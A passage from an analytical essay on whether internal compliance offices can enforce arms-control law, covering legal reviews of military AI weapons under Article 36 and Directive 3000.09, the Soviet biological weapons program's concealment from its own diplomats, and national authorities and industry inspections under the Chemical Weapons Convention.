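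If reviews were a legal duty rather than a policy, another government could complain that a missing or careless one was itself a violation, even if the weapon turned out to be lawful. A policy is also easier to change than a legal duty, because the officials who wrote it can shorten it or make exceptions.

Some lawyers think the two countries still have a duty to review new weapons. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which both have joined, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields an AI system without checking whether it can use the system lawfully. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review, but he thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it applies only before forces field the weapon and covers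 only the law of war.

Few of the states that accepted Article 36 seem to follow it. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, which leaves more than 150 parties with no known practice. Some of them may review weapons without disclosing it. Others may buy weapons abroad and assume the seller has reviewed them, but the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) points out that a seller's review does not relieve the buyer of its own obligation.

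### How a review works

A review should begin as early as possible, when a program office first proposes a weapon or, for an import, while the ministry is still considering the offer. For a new artillery shell, the lawyer would want ballistics data, test results, computer models, medical assessments of the wounds and studies of what the shell leaves in the soil. She has to understand the file well enough to notice when a test is missing, but she doesn't have to be an engineer.

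She would probably look for a specific ban first. Treaties forbid chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, so a shell containing nerve agent would fail at this point.

If no treaty bans the shell, she applies more general rules. The shell must not cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what its military purpose requires. A group of states applied this reasoning in the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration, which renounced small exploding projectiles because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action. The shell must also not be indiscriminate, so gunners must be able to aim it at a military target and limit its effects to that target. Cyber weapons can fail this test too. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a tool that attacks everyone who uses a particular website, whether or not they are combatants.

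The lawyer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. She may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. Conditions matter because Article 36 covers weapons whose use would be prohibited in "some" circumstances as well as "all" of them. For example, she might approve a shell for use in open country but set a minimum distance from houses.

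It is hard to find a clear public case of a legal reviewer stopping a weapon that a military service badly wanted. States keep most reviews secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that reviews have no effect. But the secrecy also means that outsiders must largely take on trust the main claim for reviews, that they keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield.

The best-known dispute over a new weapon in recent decades shows the limits of even an honest review. In 1988 the US Army's top uniformed lawyer concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against enemy troops, although the lasers might blind them. In 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and that October states banned blinding lasers in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The lawyer had applied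 the law as he understood it, and governments then changed it. As Goussac and Liivoja point out, a review applies existing rules. It can't settle what the rules should be, including how much human involvement they should require when a machine picks a target.

### A model that changes after its review

AI makes it harder to decide what to review. Goussac and Liivoja describe AI as a set of techniques that armed forces use for many jobs, including targeting, command and intelligence, rather than as a category of weapon. A program that ranks intelligence reports can't hurt anyone by itself, but a commander may bomb a building because of its ranking. The relevant law is broader too. Human rights law may apply if soldiers use the program outside an armed conflict, and the rules on self-defense may apply if it helps a government decide whether to go to war.

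Suppose an army buys a model that recognizes armored vehicles in drone video. It marks each vehicle on a screen, and an operator decides whether to fire. In March a lawyer clears the model for use in open country, provided that the operator checks every vehicle. In June the company that made the model retrains it on new imagery from a farming region where the army expects to fight.

The army then tests both versions on the same 1,000 pictures, 900 of military vehicles and 100 of civilian ones. These are invented results:

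| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed, out of 900 | 58 | 30 |
| Civilian vehicles marked as military, out of 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 96% |

The June version is better at finding tanks, but it is now five times as likely to mark a farmer's tractor as a target. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so the lawyer cares much more about those ten tractors than about the two-point rise in accuracy.

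Whether the June version is "new" under Article 36 depends on which changes count. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, addresses the same question for software that users constantly modify. According to the Lieber Institute's summary, "significant changes" should lead to a new review, but "minor changes" that don't affect what the tool does in operations should not. A different screen layout would be minor, but the June retraining is significant because it changes which vehicles the operator sees marked as targets.

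Nobody could have known this before the test. An engineer who had only added more pictures might in good faith have called it a minor update. It would therefore be sensible to test every new version automatically and to set the threshold for a new legal review in advance. The March clearance could, for example, require a version to go back to the lawyer if it marks more than three in 100 civilian vehicles as military. A version should also go back if the army wants to use it in a town. Moving even the unchanged March version from open country to a town would raise new legal questions.

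An AI system's behavior is harder to predict than a shell's, and Goussac and Liivoja list three reasons. Reviewers often can't inspect how a model reaches its answer. The model may fail when conditions differ from its training data. And an enemy may tamper with that data so that the model misclassifies certain targets in ways ordinary tests don't reveal. Working closely with technical experts helps only up to a point, because even developers can't always explain why such systems act as they do, as Buchan notes.

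For the June version, the lawyer would need tests on pictures the company had not used in training. The pictures should show the weather, dust and camouflage that soldiers will meet, and the results should list errors on civilian vehicles separately. With only 100 civilian vehicles in the sample, the rise from two errors to ten could partly be chance, so she should ask for several hundred more, including plenty of tractors. She would also want to know where the new imagery came from and who labelled it.

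No single organisation is likely to have all of this. The state has the legal duty to review, but much of the evidence belongs to the company, including the training imagery, the earlier versions and its own test results. The company may regard these as trade secrets or as potential evidence against it in a lawsuit. The army has combat footage that it may be unable to show the company, and perhaps a range where it can park old tanks among farm machinery. Cyber forces try out their tools on simulated networks, also called "ranges", but realistic ones remain hard to build.

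The lawyer also has to learn that a June version exists. Two American rules might help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the armed forces from their suppliers, but it would also give the army notice of the retraining. Someone would still have to tell the lawyer, and the word "materially" again raises the question of which changes count. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the other rule, which since September has required Pentagon software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It covers writing code with AI, but a similar record for the target model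 would let the lawyer see what had changed since March.

### Lawyers and commanders

Buchan argues that a review should be a two-way process that helps commanders understand how they can lawfully use complex technology. In the example, the lawyer knows that the June version confuses tractors with armored vehicles, and the commander knows that his troops will reach the farms in the middle of the harvest. If neither tells the other, the army could use a dangerous model despite having a careful legal opinion on it.

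According to the Lieber Institute, Germany reviews cyber tools as it plans operations and links the review to the precautions the law requires before an attack. This makes sense for tools that forces build for one target and keep changing. It would also suit a target-recognition model, because the legal assessment depends heavily on where the army uses it.

Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers reviewing an AI system in the field may lack the technical knowledge to assess it and have no practical way to reach people who have that knowledge. The advisers would also be deciding under the pressure of an operation, with the commander wanting an answer. A central office could instead test each version and record its weaknesses, leaving the lawyer in the field to judge whether a particular attack falls within the conditions.

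### Directive 3000.09

The United States also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development. Before the forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, as must the under secretary for acquisition.

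None of the three reviewers signs as a lawyer. The General Counsel has a representative on the working group that advises them, and the ordinary legal review is separate. The directive gives the reviewers formal authority, since a covered weapon can't go ahead without their signatures unless the deputy secretary waives the review for "urgent military need".

However, it doesn't apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that aren't weapons. It also exempts from senior review most weapons for which an operator picks the target, and some defenses that fire at incoming attacks under human supervision. The vehicle-recognition model would probably avoid the senior review because a person decides whether to fire. If the army let the drone fire by itself, the same model would be part of an autonomous weapon and the officials would have to sign.

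CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software used from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more programs under the directive, including some that look like office software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

Before the directive was revised in 2023, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, as FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. The process may also have been confusing, since Breaking Defense quotes a complaint that it wasn't clear whom to talk to or how to start. The 2023 update created the working group to collect information for the senior officials, but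 Horowitz said it did not change who had to approve a weapon.

On June 5, 2026, NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and review it every year after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by late November, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. If it did change the directive, the law requires it to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain why.

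NSPM-11 may lead to both faster approvals and better testing, because it directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how a 90-day rewrite would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that would turn allied countries against American bases.

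Congress may write the review into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would do so and would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon and that it is uncertain whether the Senate provisions will become law. A defense secretary would find a statute harder to shorten than a directive.

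A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28 covers legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, which the armed forces want quickly because of drone flights over American bases. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete these reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Under a corrected version from November, completed reviews go to the General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must also record delays and denials of requests to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction".

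Ten days may be enough time to review a net gun or a familiar jammer. For a model that chooses among objects in a crowded sky, whether ten days is enough depends largely on who decides that the lawyer has all the information she needs. If she can insist on getting missing test results before the ten days begin, the deadline might even help her by giving the program office a reason to supply them. But if the program office makes that decision, she may have ten days to approve something she doesn't understand.

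### Secret reviews and foreign governments

Defenders of legal reviews say the reviews also build confidence between states. Goussac and Liivoja note that military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way for a state to show that it can use its systems lawfully. In their view, a state can reassure others by explaining when and how it reviews a system, and against which standards, even if it keeps the results and technical details secret.

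A rival government could learn only a little about the June version this way. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09 and names the officials who must sign. But a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The published procedure would look the same whether the reviewers had rejected ten weapons or none. A chemical weapons inspector, by contrast, can visit a factory and compare what is there with the state's declaration.

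When states disclose their review procedures, others can more easily spot a missing review than judge whether a review was any good. If a government can't say which office reviews its weapons, other states have a reason to worry. Allies can learn more, since a buyer that has to do its own review can ask the seller for test data. Without revealing how a weapon works, a state could also publish how many systems it reviewed each year, how many it approved with conditions, and how many it reviewed again after an update.

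American law already requires the defense secretary to report to Congress each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to tell it about any waiver under the directive. This might reassure foreign governments somewhat if they thought Congress would object to an unsatisfactory report.

A new international agreement could set minimum standards for reviews, but states are not close to agreeing on one. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their seventh review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international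 'killer robots' pact*. Press accounts of the outcome mention no decision on legal reviews. Procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from examining how states were implementing the existing convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Competence

Of the four conditions for a working office, AI strains competence most. A good lawyer with a checklist can review an artillery shell, because engineers have long known how to measure what a shell does. The same lawyer could follow every step on the checklist and still approve the June version if the file contained an accuracy figure but nobody had counted the tractors.

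The United States is trying to improve its testing. A 2025 defense law requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. NSPM-11 also called for standard methods of testing AI across the security agencies, due in early October. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The Senate bill would put that office in charge of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Legal advice also matters more now because, since January, Pentagon policy has required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

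Hiring a few engineers for the legal office would help, but they would have little to examine if the company kept the earlier versions and the test data to itself. The army would need a contract that let its own testers run each new version on pictures the company had never seen, before any operator used it. The lawyer would also need the authority to withhold clearance until the testers had done this.

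## Can a compliance office see a secret program? The Soviet biological weapons case

A reviewer can't examine a weapon that nobody has told her about. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program is the largest known example of this problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and violated it from the time it came into force in March 1975, while Soviet diplomats defended their country's record.

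### Signing the ban and enlarging the program

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. In his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) points out that the two governments deleted the British draft's provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program, which had existed since 1928.

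In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the expansion mainly to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo (the party's top decision-making body). Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology and seems to have thought that weapons were the way to get it. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left most military questions to the defense ministry, and officials who learned that he favored something carried it out without asking why. In Zilinskas's account, nobody had the job of comparing the plan with the treaty that the same government was negotiating.

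The General Staff, the high command of the armed forces, created the 15th Directorate to run the program. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development across the ministries, may have had little say in the original decision but became crucial to sustaining the program. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to the 15th Directorate. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health had their own laboratories and plants. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

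The program's size is hard to reconcile with Chayes's theory. It needed several ministries to cooperate for nearly two decades, so by his reasoning somebody should have objected on behalf of the treaty. But most participants knew only their own part. According to Zilinskas, the program was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and full access required a special "F clearance". The extra secrecy prompted by the treaty made the program harder for a treaty lawyer to find.

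Fisher's fence works only if subordinates know what the rules forbid. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. They had a motive to claim ignorance, but if they were telling the truth, they couldn't have refused an order on the ground that it broke the treaty.

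### No access, 1971 to 1989

The Soviet military seems to have hidden its biological weapons program from most of the country's diplomats in the 1970s and 1980s, but Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko may have been an exception from the beginning. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that Gromyko wanted the convention for propaganda purposes and that the military told the leadership to sign it because, without inspections, nobody would know whether the country complied. If Shevchenko was right, Gromyko knew that the armed forces did not intend to comply, even if he did not know which laboratories were involved.

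Lower officials had to defend the government's story with no way to check it. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected district, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When American diplomats complained, the Foreign Ministry accused them of damaging the convention. A diplomat who believed the meat story could repeat it sincerely, which made him more useful to the program than one who knew the truth.

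By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the program under the heading "Special Problems". Negotiators were then working on a ban on chemical weapons, and the leadership apparently expected the ban to bring foreign inspectors. Leitenberg reports that the leadership considered destroying the program's stockpiles but keeping everything else. Eduard Shevardnadze, foreign minister since 1985, belonged to the Politburo, so he may have learned about the program then.

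In October 1989 Soviet scientists proposed something close to a national compliance office. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1989), whose delegates met them in Moscow, each country would set up a committee to monitor its own compliance with the convention and inspect the other's. The committee would include members of parliament, officials from the foreign, defense and health ministries, and ten to twelve independent scientists, all serving for four or five years. It would have had ample competence and some protection. Members would have received permanent visas to visit the other country, but the American notes record no right to enter secret programs at home.

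The scientists may have meant it sincerely. But the meeting took place at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had directed until his death. A later director, whom Zilinskas quotes, said the institute had been one of the main bodies carrying out the government's decrees on what he called biosecurity. A Foreign Ministry official joined the two delegations for lunch. A few weeks later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed another institute in the Biopreparat system, defected to Britain and began to describe the program.

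### Access without authority, January 1990

Soviet officials realized that Pasechnik could expose them. Their papers from the next few months survive because Vitaly Kataev, who worked on defense for the Central Committee staff, kept copies. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes them. In December 1989 officials decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes, though the memo recording this decision contained a hint that the military compound might be involved.

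On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. The draft proposed telling the West that the Soviet Union was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident, and offering to exchange some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict the government's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister and veteran arms control negotiator, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

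The diplomats had known enough to propose a little openness, but they dropped the idea within a day of the military's objection. The process was formally an ordinary interagency one, with a draft, written comments and a revised text. Karpov's ministry could take part but had no power to insist on anything.

Two Central Committee staff members then complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft, because he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them, Kataev, had taken part in negotiations on strategic and chemical weapons, according to the Hoover Institution's *Kataev (Vitalii Leonidovich) papers, 1966-2001*. So at least one Soviet arms controller knew about the secret program and was helping to protect it.

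### Diplomats as cover, May to August 1990

The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dated it to mid-March in his testimony and has given 15 May elsewhere. Hoffman's date of 14 May is the most reliable, because he had the notes of Alexander Bessmertnykh, the senior deputy foreign minister who received the ambassadors. It also fits with a letter about the program that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev and Shevardnadze on 15 May. That letter may explain why Leitenberg has given 15 May as the date of the protest.

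The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote the Soviet reply to the protest. Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov reportedly told him that he knew who Alibekov was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true." The story seems to depend on the account of Alibekov, who defected in 1992 and became known in the United States as Ken Alibek. But it is consistent with the January papers, since Karpov had already tried and failed to reveal something. If the story is accurate, one of the country's most senior arms control officials knew that a statement to foreign governments was false and couldn't stop it.

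The American government had prepared a similar message differently a year earlier, when Moscow asked for information about American biological activities. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) shows that an official at the arms control agency drafted the cable reporting the American answer, and that the clearance list included the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office. Several agencies therefore had a chance to spot a false statement, but this would have helped only if somebody on the list had known about any secret work.

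On 15 May Zaikov wrote to Shevardnadze about the Soviet program. On 17 May Shevardnadze took the American secretary of state, James Baker, sightseeing outside Moscow, and in the car Baker handed him a paper on the program. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

At the end of July, officials met in Zaikov's office to prepare Shevardnadze's answer. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), already contained the sentence "We have no biological weapons." The final text, *Biological weapons*, kept it and added that the leadership had ordered the authorities to ensure "rigorous compliance" with the convention and that the government was considering criminal penalties for violations. Shevardnadze was to offer new laws as evidence that his country was complying, although it was not. In his memoirs, he later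 described "an unpleasant story" in his dealings with Baker and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

In 1990, at least the most senior Soviet diplomats knew about the program, contrary to the claim that the diplomats didn't know. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze was in on the secret. He had argued publicly for openness and built up trust with Baker, which made him a much more persuasive spokesman for the program than a general from the 15th Directorate.

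It is less certain how much anyone outside the program knew. Leitenberg believes the papers prove beyond doubt that Gorbachev knew his country had an illegal program. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter, which he describes as a very selective account. He concludes that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to foreigners. An office can therefore have access to briefings and still have no way to check whether they are true.

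The cover story did create a problem for the military. To make his denial convincing, Shevardnadze offered to let the Americans visit any facility they had named. After long negotiations, American and British experts made the first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

### Two American episodes

The United States also had secret biological activities that the responsible officials did not know about, though on a much smaller scale. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Leitenberg writes that the CIA and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, learned of this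 only in early 1971. The government ended the deception by the middle of that year, before it signed the convention.

The operation broke no treaty, because there was none yet, but it told the Soviet Union that the president's announcement was a lie. It might look like an explanation for the Soviet expansion, especially given what the KGB was telling scientists. Leitenberg doesn't think so. He found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, and his interviews with former officials and scientists led him to conclude that it did not affect the decision. (Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so their silence about a decision made in 1971 is weaker evidence than the interviews.)

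When the American academy delegates met their Soviet colleagues in 1989, they listed the ways the U.S. government checked its biological defense work, including congressional committees, budget hearings and an environmental impact statement that weighed more than two kilograms. They left a copy of the statement in Moscow.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three projects that had largely escaped this kind of scrutiny. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet biological bomb, without live agent. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and used it to make harmless microbes. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

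The convention permits work on germs for protective purposes, and officials defended all three projects on that ground. The bomb was the hardest to defend because the convention also bans equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A bomb that disperses germs is a means of delivery whatever its builder intends. One could argue that the CIA's copy was designed only to measure a threat, but other governments would have been unlikely to accept the same explanation from Russia.

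Government lawyers had approved the CIA's project as defensive, but some Clinton administration officials worried that it violated the convention. White House officials reportedly did not know about the Nevada plant. After the article appeared, the Pentagon said that it would finish a legal review and consult other agencies and Congress before making the modified germ. As far as the public record shows, the agencies that wanted the work were the first to judge whether it was legal, and nobody outside them had to approve all three projects. The Pentagon's process for clearing special access programs doesn't cover the CIA.

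These projects were small and at least arguably lawful, so they differ in substance from the Soviet program. But they show that lawyers can review a secret project and still leave out the people best placed to disagree. A treaty specialist at the State Department might have asked how the convention's other members would view the bomb, a question the agency's own lawyer had less reason to raise.

### What exposed the Soviet program

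Pasechnik exposed the program, not a Soviet legal adviser or compliance office, and Western governments then used what he had told them. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close it. They did so privately, and in January 1993 a British minister was still telling parliament that the exchanges were confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard 1993). The secrecy may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to back down, but it also meant that the many Soviet diplomats who did not know about the program heard nothing from the West that might have led them to ask questions.

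Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the program in 1992, under American pressure, and ordered it ended. Later that year, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Russia promised them access to its military biological facilities. The defense ministry resisted, and the negotiations collapsed in 1996. Western experts got into the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, largely because American and European programs were paying to convert them to civilian work. According to the Acronym Institute, US government auditors found in 2000 that Russia had "consistently rebuffed" requests to inspect the military institutes.

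The Soviet case suggests that a legal right to look for violations is unlikely to be enough if the people running a secret program also decide who is cleared for it and write the briefings. No Soviet office had that right, so the case doesn't prove that an internal office can never find a secret violation. Such an office would also need an outside check on the access lists and an independent source of facts, such as inspectors, foreign intelligence or employees who can report a violation without having to flee the country. Even these sources may reveal a program without ending it.

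Yeltsin was president and knew the program existed, yet he still relied on the military to tell him whether it had stopped. He promised to dismiss the officers who had run it but did not. General Valentin Yevstigneev, who headed the 15th Directorate until 1992, went on to lead what *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) calls a "renamed but otherwise little altered body" until the end of 2000. Zilinskas writes that by then Vladimir Putin had reversed Yeltsin's admission, and Russia's official position became that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

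## Does civilian reporting reach the military? National authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention did not assign anyone to visit Soviet laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has inspectors from the OPCW, but the national authorities that deal with them get most of their information from factories. Whether these authorities also learn what soldiers and intelligence officers are doing depends on what they can ask under the treaty and whom they can ask.

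### The law and the office

Article VII requires each party to adopt national measures, including criminal penalties for anyone on its territory who does what the Convention forbids the state to do, and for its nationals who do so abroad. The treaty text on the US government's Convention website describes the national authority as a "national focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and other parties. This description does not mention a right to question senior military officers.

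According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 parties, all except Somalia, had named a national authority by July 2025. But the OPCW counted only 166 parties with an implementing law, and only 130 whose law covered all of its basic measures, up from 107 in 2013. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 parties that had reported no law answered the latest questionnaire.

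States place their national authorities in different parts of government. The American authority is the State Department, while India set up its own in the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister. In China, an office in the industry ministry does the authority's daily work, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Bangladesh's authority belongs to the Armed Forces Division.

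A national authority in a foreign ministry understands the treaty and the other governments, but it usually needs another agency to collect data from factories. One in an industry ministry is familiar with the factories, though the ministry may also see them as clients, and it has little standing with the army. An authority inside the armed forces probably hears more about military chemistry than either, but the armed forces are then reporting on themselves.

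Wherever it sits, the national authority depends on other ministries for information. The OPCW found that those ministries may not tell some authorities about new laws relevant to the Convention. An authority that misses a published regulation is unlikely to learn about a secret laboratory. A statute can at least make clear that it also binds the government. In Canada, *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* has a section that binds the Crown, meaning the state itself, though someone in the government still has to enforce it.

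### What an aspirin factory reports

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much civilian industry uses them. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals. The thresholds below are annual amounts from the treaty. The site numbers come from the OPCW (2025), which counted 5,502 declarable sites in 80 countries at the end of 2024.

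| Category | Examples | Declare above | Open to inspection above | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams, or any amount for defensive work | The same | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount | 229 | 42 |
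| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Aspirin, many pesticides | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes 250 tonnes of aspirin a year and nothing else. Aspirin isn't on any of the schedules, but the factory is over the 200-tonne reporting threshold. By the end of February, the company sends a form to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also licenses exports. The form gives the company's name, the factory's location, its main activities and roughly how many plants on the site make such chemicals. The company reports production as a range, in this case under 1,000 tonnes, and the treaty doesn't require it to name aspirin.

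The Commerce Department combines this form with the others, and the State Department sends the American declaration to The Hague by the end of March. Firms that handle more dangerous chemicals must also report their plans. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the deadlines as 90 days before the start of the year for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days for Schedules 2 and 3.

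If the Ohio factory made a pesticide containing phosphorus, it would have to report once it produced more than 30 tonnes. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant equipped to work with these elements is easier to convert to making chemical weapons. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The explosives exemption covers some factories whose main customer is the army.

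### A day with the inspectors

The OPCW picks factories like this one partly at random, using software that also takes into account geography and what the organisation knows about each site. A country can receive no more than 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites combined, so a factory in a country with hundreds of these sites is less likely to be inspected. If every site had the same chance, the aspirin factory would be inspected about once every 32 years on average, with roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one inspection in a decade.

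The American government would get at least 120 hours' notice before the team reached the factory, and the inspection could last no more than 24 hours. The inspectors would check that the factory does what its declaration says, and particularly that it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. They would look at the reactors, raw materials and waste, and ask whether the equipment made sense for aspirin, which might not need unusually heavy ventilation or corrosion-resistant reactors.

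Inspectors can see production records only if the American escorts agree that this would help. In other parts of the site, the company can negotiate what the inspectors see, and may cover equipment or turn off computer screens. Inspectors may take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis.

None of the 200 inspections ended with an "uncertainty", in the OPCW's terminology, but 11 raised issues that needed more attention. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended that the state put more information in its declarations, and errors in declarations led three teams to sites that were not open to inspection. The inspections therefore find faulty declarations. Their failure to find illegal production is harder to interpret, because the result would be the same if nobody was attempting it or if the inspectors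 were missing it.

The number of inspections fell from 241 a year before the pandemic to 80 in 2021. It has since recovered only to 200 and could fall again. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned diplomats that late payments by member states might force the organisation to cut core activities. The article singles out the United States.

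### The American delay

The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, days before it came into force, and had to submit its first declarations within about a month. The Pentagon declared its weapons stockpile on time, and inspectors were soon at American military sites, but American chemical companies reported nothing for almost three years.

The US president could order the army to open its depots, but he needed a statute to make private companies file declarations or admit foreign inspectors. Congress passed one in October 1998. The Commerce Department published its Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations at the end of December 1999, and companies filed their declarations in the first months of 2000. The first industry inspection followed that May. Other governments complained that their firms had been receiving inspectors while American competitors had not.

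In this case the civilian side was the late one, so armies are not always the hardest part of a state to bring under a treaty. But the same statute let the president refuse any inspection he decided might threaten national security, a right the Convention gives no state. American law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

### Why the companies agreed

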